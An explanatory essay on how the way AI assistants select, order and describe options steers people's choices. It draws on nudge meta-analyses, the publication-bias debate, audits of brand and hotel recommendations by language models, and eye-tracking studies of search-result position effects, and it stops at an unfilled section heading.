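# How selection, framing, ordering and defaults in assistant answers steer users' choices

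## How the presentation of options changes what people choose

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude factual questions, but also which laptop to buy, what to read next or which remedy to take for a cold. There are usually more options than fit in an answer, so the assistant leaves some out, orders the rest and chooses words to describe them. Each of these steps can change what the person does. Psychologists and economists studied such effects for decades before AI assistants existed, mostly with menus, forms, letters and shop shelves. Researchers studying AI answers have inherited their methods and their disagreements.

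Take an ordinary request. A user pastes in ten mobile phone plans and asks which one to take. The assistant names three of them, puts one first (call it Plan A) and calls it the best overall. The user takes Plan A. The recommendation is the visible part of this answer, but producing it took a good many decisions:

- which three plans to name, and so which seven to drop;
- which of the three to put at the top;
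- what to write about each plan, in what tone and at what length;
- which criteria to compare them on (monthly price, data allowance, coverage, contract length);
- whether to pick a winner at all, and what to call it;
- whether to mention the seven missing plans, or any commission that the assistant's operator earns;
- whether to answer straight away or first ask how much data the user gets through in a month.

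"Decision" is a loose word here, because people at the company behind the assistant may never have thought about phone plans. But every item on the list could have turned out differently, and the user saw only one version.

### Choice architecture

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented to the person choosing. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They define a nudge as something that influences behaviour in a predictable way without removing any options or changing economic incentives. Putting salad before chips is a nudge, but taxing chips isn't, because the tax changes the incentives.

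*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), the largest collection of nudge experiments, sorts them into three categories, and the phone-plan answer fits two. "Decision structure" covers the arrangement of the alternatives, which includes the order of the plans and the choice of a winner. "Decision information" covers their description, which includes the wording. The third, "decision assistance", covers help, such as a reminder, in carrying out an intention the person already has, and has less to do with this kind of answer.

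### Measuring a steering effect

The steering effect is the difference in the share of people who pick an option under two different presentations of the same choice. Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 people who want a phone plan. A random draw gives 1,000 of them an answer with Plan A at the top and the other 1,000 an answer with Plan B at the top; the plans, prices and descriptions stay identical. If 420 people in one group and 300 in the other take Plan A, the steering effect on Plan A is

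42% − 30% = 12 percentage points (pp).

The random draw puts thrifty people, heavy data users and people in a hurry in both groups in roughly equal numbers, so any gap between the groups comes from the order of the plans or from luck. An assistant's ordinary chat logs can't separate the effect of order from what users already preferred. If the assistant put Plan A first for users who had mentioned a tight budget, and Plan A is cheap, those users would have leaned towards it anyway.

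Chance also produces differences between groups, and the standard error measures their typical size. For two groups of *n* people each, with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference is √[*p*₁(1−*p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1−*p*₂)/*n*]. With 1,000 people per group, it is 2.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval around the 12-point difference runs from about 8 to 16. With 100 people per group, the interval runs from about −1 to 25, which includes no effect at all. Most of the problems in the nudge literature start with studies this small.

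The 12-point difference compares two orderings of the plans, and neither is a more natural baseline than the other. It is also a net figure, so at least 12 people in 100 would have chosen differently under the other ordering. The share could be higher, since a few people may distrust whatever comes first and turn away from it.

Companies routinely run experiments of this type on live products. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes one in which Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each for five weeks. In each group, titles from a favoured category, such as unscripted shows or films in a particular language, took some of the places on screen that other titles would have had. The catalogue stayed the same for everyone. Screen space is finite, so, as with the phone plans, making one option more prominent makes another less prominent.

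### A changed choice, a changed preference, an intention

People use "steering" for at least three different things, and an experiment like the one with Plan A measures only one of them.

It measures a changed choice. More people took Plan A, on that day, with that answer in front of them.

Presentation has changed a preference lastingly if users now think better of Plan A and would pick it next year from a plain list. Testing this requires a follow-up, and most experiments on presentation record only one choice. Studies that did follow people over time have found mixed results. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) draws on work about home energy reports, the letters that tell households how much power they use. After the letters stop, the effect fades by 10 to 20 percent a year, slowly enough to suggest that some households formed a habit. A default, the option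 people end up with if they do nothing, persists without repetition because nobody has to choose again, so a customer can stay on a phone contract for years without coming to like it. The paper also cites a finding that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours, not on whether the nudge was disclosed. If that holds up, much of the effect of nudges is to tip people between options they were already willing to take.

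People who complain that an assistant steers its users often mean that someone wants those users to choose Plan A. Intention can't be inferred from the size of the effect, which would be the same whether the operator sold the top place or the model had seen more praise of Plan A in its training text. The nudge literature makes it easy to miss this difference between effect and intention, because a nudge has a designer with a goal, and researchers count an effect as positive when people move towards that goal. There may be no such goal behind an AI answer.

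### The size of the effects, and the dispute over it

Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies, with over two million participants, to estimate one average effect for the whole field. They used Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, so that a study of calories could be compared with a study of pension contributions. They first published an average of *d* = 0.45, which became 0.43 after a correction to the data. According to *How effective is nudging? #3*, a post on the political scientist's blog erikgahner.dk, the correction changed 50 effect sizes, most of them slightly, and removed a few that came from a retracted study. An effect of 0.43 is large in practice, enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from 30% to about 48%.

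Mertens and colleagues themselves found signs of publication bias, the tendency of researchers to submit, and journals to print, positive and statistically significant results. The small phone-plan experiment shows how this inflates an average. With 100 people a group, a difference has to reach about 13 pp to count as significant. Suppose the true effect is 3 pp and fifty teams run the experiment. If only the few teams that get 13 pp or more by luck publish, the average published effect will be at least four times the true one.

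Researchers disagree about how far to reduce the average effect to correct for publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought the bias severe. They cite a convention for judging bias by the link between a study's imprecision and the size of its effect, and the link in these data falls in the severe range. They corrected for the bias by fitting many models of it and giving most weight to those that predict the data best. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data. One estimates how much less likely statistically insignificant results are to be published and reweights the studies accordingly. Another averages only the studies big enough to detect the effect in question, and the third fills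 in studies that seem to be missing. The final column of the table converts *d* into a share by the usual formula (*d* times π/√3 gives the change in log-odds).

| Estimate of the average nudge | *d* | Share picking an option that 30% would pick without the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.43 | 48% |
| Maier and colleagues, all estimates | 0.04 | 32% |
| Maier and colleagues, most precise estimate from each study | 0.11 | 34% |
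| Szaszi and colleagues, reweighting | −0.01 | 30% |
| Szaszi and colleagues, large studies only | 0.07 | 33% |
| Szaszi and colleagues, filling in missing studies | 0.08 | 33% |

The title of the Maier paper is stronger than its results justify. Its Bayes factor for the overall average effect, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, is 0.95, so the data barely favour either hypothesis. With the most precise estimates, it weakly favours a real effect. The results also differ by type of nudge. Maier and colleagues found strong evidence that changes of description have no average effect. For changes of structure, which include ordering and recommending, they estimated an effect of 0.12 with an interval from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence was inconclusive. On their analysis, the layout of the phone-plan answer is therefore more likely to matter than its wording.

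Conti and colleagues report on a later meta-analysis of meta-analyses, by Hu and colleagues in 2025, which covers 1,638 studies and some 30 million participants. Its average effect size is 0.27, or 0.29 under one family of bias corrections. Another family, which removes the link between small studies and large effects, reduces the average to 0.004, though Hu and colleagues warn that corrections of that kind can overshoot. Whether the effect is modest or close to zero still depends on which statistical model of the missing studies one believes.

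Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticizes the models used to correct for unpublished results. About 91% of the published estimates are positive. The models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so when the curve's centre is near zero, they imply that many nudges backfired and went unpublished. But the same data would arise if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired, and the data alone cannot show which explanation is right. Using only the positive results and a method that doesn't assume a bell curve, the paper estimates their average effect at 0.37 and expects about 72% of the significant ones to be significant again in an exact repeat. The 72% is the more useful figure. The 0.37 needs more care because an average of positive results is bound to be positive. Even a bell curve centred on exactly zero, with a standard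 deviation of 0.5, has a positive half that averages 0.40. A separate check in *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (2025) is consistent with the replication estimate. Of the 261 nudge results that were significant at the 5% level, 202 passed a threshold designed to keep false positives to about one in ten.

The average effect of nudges may be the wrong measure of steering, because it subtracts the nudges that backfired from those that worked. That suits a government that wants people to eat more vegetables, but a user who rejected Plan A because the assistant pushed it too hard has also had their choice changed by the presentation. For steering, the spread of effects around the average in both directions matters more, and every side finds that spread large. Assuming severe bias, Szaszi and colleagues estimate an average of 0.08, with 95% of effects within 1.00 of it. They add that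 uneven publication bias may itself produce much of that spread, so this is an upper estimate. The research blog Data Colada objects to pooling the 447 effects at all, arguing that they do not measure the same thing. Replication Index traced the most extreme of them, *d* = 3.08, to a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Customers who cleared their plates all got the same maximum score, which shrank the standard deviation and inflated *d*. Measured by calories over the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, a 2025 review by Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, concludes that the same nudge can work, fail or backfire depending on conditions, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

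Statistical corrections rely on guesses about the missing studies. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided this problem by obtaining the full record of trials from two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. The record covered 126 randomised trials with 23 million people. In academic journals, the average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points, a third above the control groups' level. In the government trials, it raised take-up by 1.4 points, or 8%. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap, and that differences between the nudges explain most of the rest.

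The 1.4 pp average is the most trustworthy in this literature, but it does not transfer directly to the phone plans. The government trials consisted mostly of reminders, simplified letters and similar messages, and DellaVigna and Linos excluded changes of default from the comparison. Such messages reach busy people who had not planned to act that day. The user with ten phone plans has already decided to pick one, has asked for the answer, and may have no strong preference among them. Presentation could therefore have a much larger effect on that user, though only an experiment on such answers could show whether it does. Even at 1.4 pp, if a million people put the same question to the same assistant, Plan A would gain 14,000 customers.

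## Which options the answer names and which it leaves out

A nudge, as Thaler and Sunstein define it, takes no option away. Strictly speaking, an answer that names three of ten phone plans doesn't either, since the other seven are still on sale. But a user who reads only that answer has just three plans to choose from, even if they distrust every recommendation in it.

### The consideration set

A person's consideration set is the few options they actually weigh, out of all that exist. Consumer researchers have worked with the idea since the 1960s. The set is small because finding and comparing options takes effort; Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, in *Are They Playing Favourites?*, cite research that puts it at three to five. The standard model of choice then has two stages, which *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) sets out plainly: a person first arrives at a consideration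 set, then picks the best option in it. The chance that someone chooses option *j* is

P(*j*) = Σ P(*C*) × P(*j* | *C*),

where the sum runs over every set *C* that contains *j*. P(*C*) is the chance that the person considers exactly the options in *C*, and P(*j* | *C*) is the chance that they pick *j* from among them. Sets without *j* add nothing.

*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) describes an AI answer to a buyer's question as "a consideration set assembled by an intermediary". In the formula, the assistant now determines much of the first factor.

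Suppose that 40% of askers would take Plan D if they weighed all ten plans, but the answer names only A, B and C. A share *s* of askers look further and weigh all ten, while the rest weigh only those three. Only askers who look further can choose Plan D, so its share falls to *s* × 40%, and up to (1 − *s*) × 40% of askers end up with a different plan from the one they would have taken. This upper limit is 36% if one asker in ten looks further and 20% if half do.

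Plan D's merits affect only the second factor, the share of people who choose it after considering it. If one in ten askers looks beyond the answer, Plan D would get at most 10% of askers, even if everyone who considered it chose it.

The calculation assumes that people who look further are typical. But those who would have wanted Plan D may already have heard of it and be more likely to look further, which would make the effect smaller. The calculation also assumes that the answer doesn't influence people who look further. Some of them will still lean towards the plan it praised, which would make the effect larger. Still, leaving an option out can prevent nearly everyone who would have chosen it from doing so, while order and wording affect only the people they persuade.

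Leaving out one option also changes how buyers compare the rest. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) analyses a theoretical model in which an assistant shortlists two products, one of them the best for the buyer. The buyer can still choose the worse one, because the shortlist determines which products the buyer compares on price and quality. A £20 plan looks expensive next to a £12 plan but reasonable next to a £45 one. The result is theoretical and involves no real shoppers, but it means that naming the best option isn't always enough for the buyer to choose it.

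### From the training text to a list of five

With web search switched off, an assistant can only name what the model learned in training. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to recommend up to five brands for each of five products: a cordless drill, a hiking jacket, a coffee maker, cat food and a boat cruise. They put each request to each model 40 times. They also compiled a list of competing brands, mostly from market data, so they could see which ones the models never named.

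DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in all 240 answers about drills. The request limited each answer to five brands, so Craftsman, Black+Decker and all other drill brands were left out. L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer were missing from the answers about hiking jackets, and Braun and Philips from those about coffee makers. A longer list of drills might have had Craftsman in sixth place, so whoever sets the length of an assistant's answers also decides how many brands are left out.

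Web search did not reduce the advantage of well-known brands in one test, even though it brings in pages the model didn't memorise. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar on 80 Italian shopping questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, with search on and with search off. With search off, being googled ten times as often was associated with an increase of 0.87 percentage points in the share of answers that named a brand. With search on, the increase was 0.89 points.

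This is less surprising than it looks for Gemini, which searched in only 44% of the cases where it could have. GPT searched almost every time, but it writes its first query before it has seen any web page. In travel, 45% of the best-known brands that GPT later mentioned were already in that first query, compared with 7% of the least-known. The gap was smaller in insurance, at 8% compared with 1%, and Monaco and colleagues report no significant gap in the other two sectors. Search did change which brands came up. Two answers to the same question named more similar brands when their search queries were more alike.

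Malthouse and colleagues find little popularity bias, while Monaco and colleagues find a persistent one. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define popularity. Malthouse and colleagues measured it with a survey score for how readily a brand comes to mind, and found that the score had little connection to which brands the models named, except for cruises. For drills and hiking jackets, the models favoured premium brands over mass-market ones. But among other signs of visibility, Google search interest best predicted how often the models named a brand and how high they ranked it, and Monaco and colleagues define popularity by search interest. Both sets of results are consistent with models naming the brands people look up, but neither shows that searches cause the naming.

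Smaller tests found the same tendency. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) counted brand names in ChatGPT's answers about cola. Major brands received 274 of the 487 mentions, and niche brands received 60.

A brand may be well known because it is good, so Monaco and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of the name from that of quality. Models ranked five product pages, one of which carried either its real brand and product name or invented ones, with every other word unchanged. On average the page ranked 3.21 under its real name and 3.65 under the invented one, where 1 is the top. When the researchers put other real brands on the page, there was no clear difference between famous and obscure ones, but even obscure real brands did better than invented ones. Once a model has the page in front of it, the ranking seems to depend on whether the name appeared in its training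 data at all, which would put companies founded after that data ends at a disadvantage.

### The hotel audit

In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) studied the final step of selection, where a model already has a few candidates and names one. They gave each of twelve models 3,024 sets of five invented hotels and asked which hotel to book. A short card for each hotel gave its guest rating, number of reviews, age of the latest review, price, whether it belonged to a chain, whether the management replied to reviews and whether it held an environmental certificate called Green Key. They randomized these details and the order of the cards. All the hotels had four stars and stood near the city centre.

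This experiment uses the same logic as the one with Plan A, but its subjects are models. A model choosing at random would pick each hotel 20% of the time.

| Change to one hotel's card | Change in the chance that a model recommends it | Worth per night |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 pp | $126 |
| Rating of 4.3 instead of 3.9 | +10.1 pp | $40 |
| Price of $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 pp | |
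| Price of $189 instead of $129 | −21.4 pp | |
| Green Key certificate | +11.6 pp | $46 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 pp | $33 |
| 420 reviews instead of 45 | +2.3 pp | $9 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 pp | $6 |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 pp | −$7 |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 pp | about $0 |
| First card instead of a later one (average) | +2.9 pp | $12 |

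The dollar figures come from dividing each effect by the effect of price. A hotel loses 30 points when its price rises from $129 to $249, or a quarter of a point per dollar, so 2.9 points are worth about $12. This conversion is crude, because a hotel loses 21.4 points over the first $60 and only 8.7 over the next $60. It also puts a top rating at $126, more than the range of prices in the experiment, so the dollar column is best read as a ranking.

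Most of the ranking is sensible. Studies of human travellers also put rating and price first and the number of reviews well behind. The certificate matters little to most people but ranks third here. Its effect ranged from 0.2 points in one model to 29.9 in another, so a certified hotel's chances depend heavily on which assistant the traveller uses. Replies from the management made no difference, although they improve a hotel's reputation with human guests.

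The order of the cards affected which hotel the models recommended, even though it carried no information about the hotels. On average, the models recommended the second card 2.1 points less often than the first, the third 2.4 points less, the fourth 3.6 and the fifth 3.7. Most of the models barely reacted to order, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first card by about 26 points. If the twelve models count equally, that one model contributes about 2.2 of the 2.9 points in the table. With a model like that, the order in which a search tool happens to return five hotels can decide which one the traveller hears about. The next section covers how travellers themselves respond to a list.

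Asking the model for its reasons doesn't reveal this. Each recommendation came with a sentence or two of explanation, and at most 0.7% of the explanations mentioned position. Chain membership appeared in 55% of one model's explanations, though it had almost no influence on the choices.

The audit's main limitation is that it starts with a list of five hotels. In a city with hundreds, most hotels have already been left out at that point. The cards also had no photographs or written reviews, every choice took a single turn in English, and the panel mixes recent models such as Claude Opus 4.8 with old ones such as Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the three authors work for Fandaqah, a travel and hospitality company that also provided the computing resources.

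### What the question gives away about the user

An assistant also narrows its list of options to suit the person asking, or who it guesses that person is. In the hotel audit, this worked largely as one would hope. The Green Key certificate was worth $65 a night when the request came from a couple who cared about sustainability and $37 when it came from a family on a budget.

A more detailed request can bring back options the assistant had left out. Malthouse and colleagues wrote 20 detailed requests for drills and 20 for hiking jackets, such as one from a teacher who needed a tough, affordable jacket for field trips. Craftsman, absent from every answer to the plain requests, appeared in 35% of answers to the detailed ones, and L.L.Bean appeared in 5%. When the researchers copied phrases from the two brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. So the models had the brands in memory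 all along, but they would rarely have mentioned L.L.Bean to the ordinary customers the company wants to reach.

Monaco and colleagues put three sentences about the buyer before each question. When the sentences described a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible, the advantage of well-known brands shrank by about a fifth.

Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, report that language models have preferences that persist across different kinds of user. They wrote 2,070 questions on ten topics, from running shoes to universities, for nine kinds of consumer, such as the budget-conscious, health-minded and environmentally concerned. In March 2025 they put the questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 from Sweden, in English, and recorded the first five names in each answer. All three models included Tesla among those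 names in about 90% of answers about electric cars. GPT-4o gave American running-shoe brands about four times as many places as European ones and seven times as many as Asian ones, although the world's ten biggest running-shoe brands by sales are four American, three European and three Asian. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, favoured the United States less, and it favoured European cities for weekend trips.

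The claim that these preferences hold across users needs some care. The models never received a description of the user, so their only information about the user was the wording of the question. The statistical test also checks only whether the tilt towards American names, averaged over the nine kinds of consumer, differs from zero. The result can be clearly positive even if the tilt is much stronger for some kinds than for others. It is therefore compatible with the finding of Monaco and colleagues that the big brands' lead shrank when the buyer was described.

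Some comparisons with real-world data are also weak. Gemini's ten most frequent weekend destinations were all in the United States, and Rienecker and colleagues compared them with the cities that draw the most international visitors. Eight of those cities are in Asia, where few people fly for a weekend. A more likely explanation for the American destinations is that the model treated a question in English as coming from an American. The answers still fail a person asking from Sweden, who was recommended Asheville and whose most frequent phone company recommendation was Verizon or T-Mobile, depending on the model.

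In the earlier version of the study, Rienecker and colleagues covered twenty topics, including governments and public services. Asked about government-run healthcare, GPT-4o put the United Kingdom among its first five names in 90% of answers, and DeepSeek put the United States among its first five in 95%. Someone who buys the wrong running shoes from a short list can return them, but someone who relies on such a list to learn which countries run good health systems may never check it. All three models are now old, and whether current ones have the same tilt is an open question.

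### Why a missing option is hard to notice

Users can question a claim in an assistant's answer more easily than they can notice an option it leaves out. If an assistant writes that Plan A has the best coverage in the country, the user can look at a coverage map, remember a friend's complaint or find the claim implausible. But they will notice that Plan D is missing only if they already know that it exists and suits them, and people who know that have less need to ask.

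Researchers also have trouble seeing what an answer leaves out. Malthouse and colleagues noticed that Craftsman was missing only because they had made their own list of brands before reading the answers. A list built from the answers would have contained the five brands that came up and looked complete. Sellers have much the same problem. Baig and colleagues point out that a hotel can't see when an assistant fails to recommend it, or how the assistant treated its competitors.

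A user who pastes in ten phone plans is in a better position to see which ones the answer left out than a user who just asks for a good plan, because the full list is in their own message. They may not go back to it, though, because they asked in order to avoid comparing ten plans.

### Does every adviser leave things out?

An adviser has to leave options out to be useful, because a user who asks for help choosing among ten plans doesn't want all ten described in full. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* cites a field experiment by Long and colleagues (2025) in which larger sets of recommendations could reduce purchases, partly because they put people off starting to search. Most travellers would be happy not to see the expensive, poorly rated hotels that the models in the audit passed over. In the phone-plan example, where one asker in ten looks further, the 36% are people whose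 choice changed, and some of them may have ended up with a better plan.

So the objection is right that omission as such is no complaint against assistants. It doesn't follow that all omissions are alike.

A page of ten search results is also a short list in practice, since the first three get over 70% of the clicks, according to research that Rienecker and colleagues cite. But a user who is unhappy with those three can still see the other seven and go to a second page, and many of the results are themselves lists of products.

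A salesperson in a shop is closer to an assistant, because the customer hears two or three names and a recommendation. But the customer also knows a good deal about the limits of that advice. The salesperson can only sell what the shop stocks and may be on commission, and the customer can see the other models on the shelf. The retailer decided what to stock and can be held responsible for that decision. Malthouse and colleagues contrast this with an AI answer, which has "no direct list curator". The names come from statistical patterns in text, and perhaps nobody decided to leave out Craftsman.

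How much this matters in practice depends on *s*, the share of people who look further, and there is little direct evidence on it. The closest evidence is about search. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) cites a July 2025 Pew Research Center report, which found that people searching on Google follow links less often when the results include an AI summary. This doesn't give a value for *s*, because Google doesn't pick at random which searches get a summary, and somebody who wanted a single fact has no reason to click. Still, Google shows links on the same page as the summary, while an assistant that shows three names and no links makes looking further harder.

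A salesperson who forgets a brand affects only that shop's customers, and the shop across the road has a different salesperson. But in the drill test, six models from three companies named the same five brands all 240 times. A user who distrusted the first answer and asked another of the six would have got the same five names, and might well have taken that as confirmation.

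## The order of options in a list

An answer that names three phone plans has to put one of them first. The order may reflect a judgement that Plan A suits the user best, or just the order in which the user pasted the plans in, and the reader can't tell which from the list alone. Either way, being at the top may make Plan A more likely to be picked. This is a position effect, a change in an option's chance of being picked that comes only from its place in the list. Most of what researchers know about position effects in people comes from search engines, which have shown ranked lists to millions of people for decades and recorded their clicks.

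### Seeing an option and liking it

The basic model of clicks has two factors. A user clicks on an item only if they notice it and it appeals to them, so

P(click at rank *k*) = P(examined at rank *k*) × P(appeals once examined).

The examination rate depends on the rank, and the appeal depends on the item. Suppose Plan A appeals to 30% of the people who read about it, and 90% of users read the top line of a list but only 30% read the bottom line. Plan A gets clicks from 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of users at the top and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% at the bottom, so the steering effect is 18 percentage points. A plan at the bottom would have to appeal to 90% of its readers to get as many clicks as Plan A gets at the top.

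If the examination rates are known, dividing an option's click rate by the examination rate gives its appeal. The result is the same in both positions, since 27% / 0.9 = 30% and 9% / 0.3 = 30%. But click logs alone aren't enough to determine examination rates. A result with few clicks in tenth place may be unattractive, or few people may have seen it.

*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that users of a platform for one-off shifts were about 10 points less likely to mark a job as a favourite when it was sixteenth in their recommendations than when it was first. The experiment randomly varied which jobs appeared in the list but not their order, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the jobs at the top and those further down. Randomizing the order as well would separate the effect of position from those differences.

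Position can also matter when people are willing to read every option, because they often stop at the first one that is good enough. Suppose readers go down a list of three plans and take the first acceptable one, and each plan has an independent 30% chance of being acceptable to a given reader. The first plan gets 30% of readers, the second 0.7 × 30% = 21% and the third 0.7 × 0.7 × 30% = 14.7%. Of the readers who take a plan, 46% take the first, although all three are equally likely to be acceptable.

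### Rank as evidence of quality

In the basic model, an item's appeal to people who read about it doesn't depend on its position. But people may treat a high rank as a sign of quality because they trust the search engine's ranking. Researchers call this trust bias. If the top place raises Plan A's appeal from 30% to 40%, its share at the top becomes 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, and dividing by the examination rate gives 40% instead of its true appeal of 30%.

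Someone who can't tell two phone plans apart, and knows that the assistant usually lists the better one first, should choose the first. But they will do the same when the order doesn't reflect which plan is better.

People click the top options more often both because of trust bias and because they look less often at the options below. To tell these effects apart, researchers need to know where people looked.

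### The Cornell experiments

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of 34 Cornell undergraduates as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as finding the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician. They got usable eye data from 29. The students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. Attention dropped from the third result down, and again after about the sixth, where the screen ended. Below that point, rank had little effect on attention.

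In a second phase, Joachims and colleagues intercepted Google's results pages before they reached the student's screen and either left the order unchanged, swapped the top two results or reversed the whole list. They recruited 22 students and got usable eye-tracking data from 16, of whom six saw the normal order, five the swapped one and five the reversed one. None of the students suspected any manipulation when asked afterwards.

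The average rank of a clicked result was 2.66 in the normal order and 4.03 in the reversed order. If the students had ignored position and clicked the same results, the average on a reversed page of ten would have been 11 − 2.66 = 8.34. If they had chosen by position alone, it would have stayed at 2.66. The observed average of 4.03 is about a quarter of the way from 2.66 to 8.34. This is only a rough gauge, because each student typed their own queries and those with the reversed list clicked less often (0.64 clicks per query instead of 0.80).

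The evidence for trust bias comes from comparing clicks with separate judges' rankings of how promising the results looked. The table combines the normal and swapped groups and counts the pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Judges' opinion | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second | Share for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result more relevant | 34 | 2 | 94% |
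| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 | 83% |
| Second result more relevant | 15 | 9 | 63% |

If relevance alone had guided the students, most of the clicks in the bottom row, where the judges preferred the second result, would have gone to that result. But relevance also influenced their clicks, since the first result's share was 94% when the judges preferred it and 63% when they preferred the second. Their trust in Google's order was reasonable, because in that order the judges preferred the first result on 36 pages and the second on 20, and saw no difference on 29.

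The numbers are small, and they come from a handful of students who each contributed many clicks, so one student's habits can strongly affect the results. Trust is also not the only explanation, since many students may have stopped at the first result that looked good enough without comparing it with the second. In the first phase, the eye tracker recorded a look at the second result before only 57% of the clicks on the first. A note that the order is arbitrary might weaken trust in the top place, but it wouldn't affect a reader who had already stopped there.

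Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, came to the same conclusion about trust. This is hardly independent confirmation, since the five people who wrote the 2005 paper all worked on this one and the design used the same three orders. The 2007 study also found that students who got a worse ranking examined it more closely but still succeeded less often than the others.

### The experiment repeated in Germany

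Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated Pan's experiment in April 2016 with 25 German students. They used prepared pages of ten results, without adverts, and new questions about Hamburg and Germany. Google's top result got about 80% of first clicks in the normal order, about 55% when moved to second place, and about 50% at the bottom of the reversed list.

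Moving this result down the list lowered its share by 25 to 30 points, and nearly all of that loss came from dropping a single place. The basic click model predicts a much larger loss at tenth place than at second, because far fewer people should examine the tenth result. A likely explanation is that the reversed list began with such poor results that the students kept reading. They spent 37.6 seconds on that page, compared with 16.5 for the normal list. In the swapped list, the result at the top was Google's second-ranked result and often good enough. An option may lose as much of its share to one decent rival just above it as to nine poor ones.

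Schultheiß and colleagues conclude that position mainly determines where people look, while relevance mainly determines where they click, and they see this as the one important difference from Pan and colleagues. Their statistical model links clicks much more strongly to relevance than to position. But the students rated the results themselves after completing each task, and a student who has just found the answer behind a link is likely to rate that link as relevant, which makes relevance look more decisive than it was. Schultheiß and colleagues see an advantage in having participants judge the results, because relevance depends on the person searching. That is a fair point, but the study can't separate how relevant a link seemed to a student before clicking from the effect of having found the answer there.

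The title suggests that users became more discerning in ten years. That's a lot to conclude from 25 people, most of whom studied library and information science or a related field and may have had lessons in web searching. The country and the questions also changed between the studies.

All these experiments are limited because their questions had right answers. New York has one tallest mountain, and a student who clicked on the wrong page would soon notice. A person choosing between phone plans may never learn that another plan would have suited them better, so an option's position can have more influence on the choice.

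### When earlier choices set the order

A list ordered by popularity adds a feedback loop, because the top item attracts choices that keep it at the top. The best-known demonstration is Music Lab, an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Participants in several separate online markets could listen to the same 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One version showed the number of earlier downloads for each song but arranged the songs randomly in a grid. Another listed them in a column with the most downloaded at the top.

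Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, reanalysed the data. In the random grid, a song's share of downloads among the first 30 visitors correlated only weakly with its later share (0.32). In the ordered list the correlation was 0.72, so an early lead was much more likely to last. Choices in the list were also less closely linked to those people made when they couldn't see the download counts (0.56, against 0.74 in the grid). The layout also changed from a grid to a column, so order may not account for the whole difference.

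The effect of early chance events weakened over time. In 15 of the 16 markets that showed counts, later visitors' choices were closer than earlier visitors' choices to those of people who had seen no counts.

### People and AI agents compared

Hashemi and colleagues ran a version of Music Lab with AI agents. They gave 13 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a randomly ordered list of 48 newly written song titles and asked each agent to pick four songs whose lyrics it would read. Most models spread their picks almost evenly over the 48 positions. Only two small ones, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, modestly favoured titles near the top. The people in Music Lab who saw a randomly ordered column favoured the top much more strongly.

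The comparison is loose because the people heard music and could stop whenever they liked, after 3.6 songs on average, while the agents read titles and had to choose exactly four. Hashemi and colleagues show the difference in a graph without a summary number, and treat the human data as a qualitative benchmark. The gap probably exists because few people go through all 48 songs, while a model receives the whole list before it answers. In the click model's terms, the agents' examination rates are close to 1 at every position. This explanation applies to long lists, and the gap could be much smaller in a list of three.

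Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, report a similar gap in shopping. They compared 7,000 sessions by agents built on five models with field data on human shoppers. Both agents and humans were less likely to inspect listings further down, but the effect was smaller for the agents, which also searched more widely. The agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. However, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that AI buyers favoured the top row of a shop page, and that telling them to ignore position didn't remove the effect.

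If assistants are more likely than people to consider the fortieth option in a list, they can undo some of the position effects in the lists they read. But an assistant then writes its own list, and the order of that list can influence the person reading it.

### From search pages to chat answers

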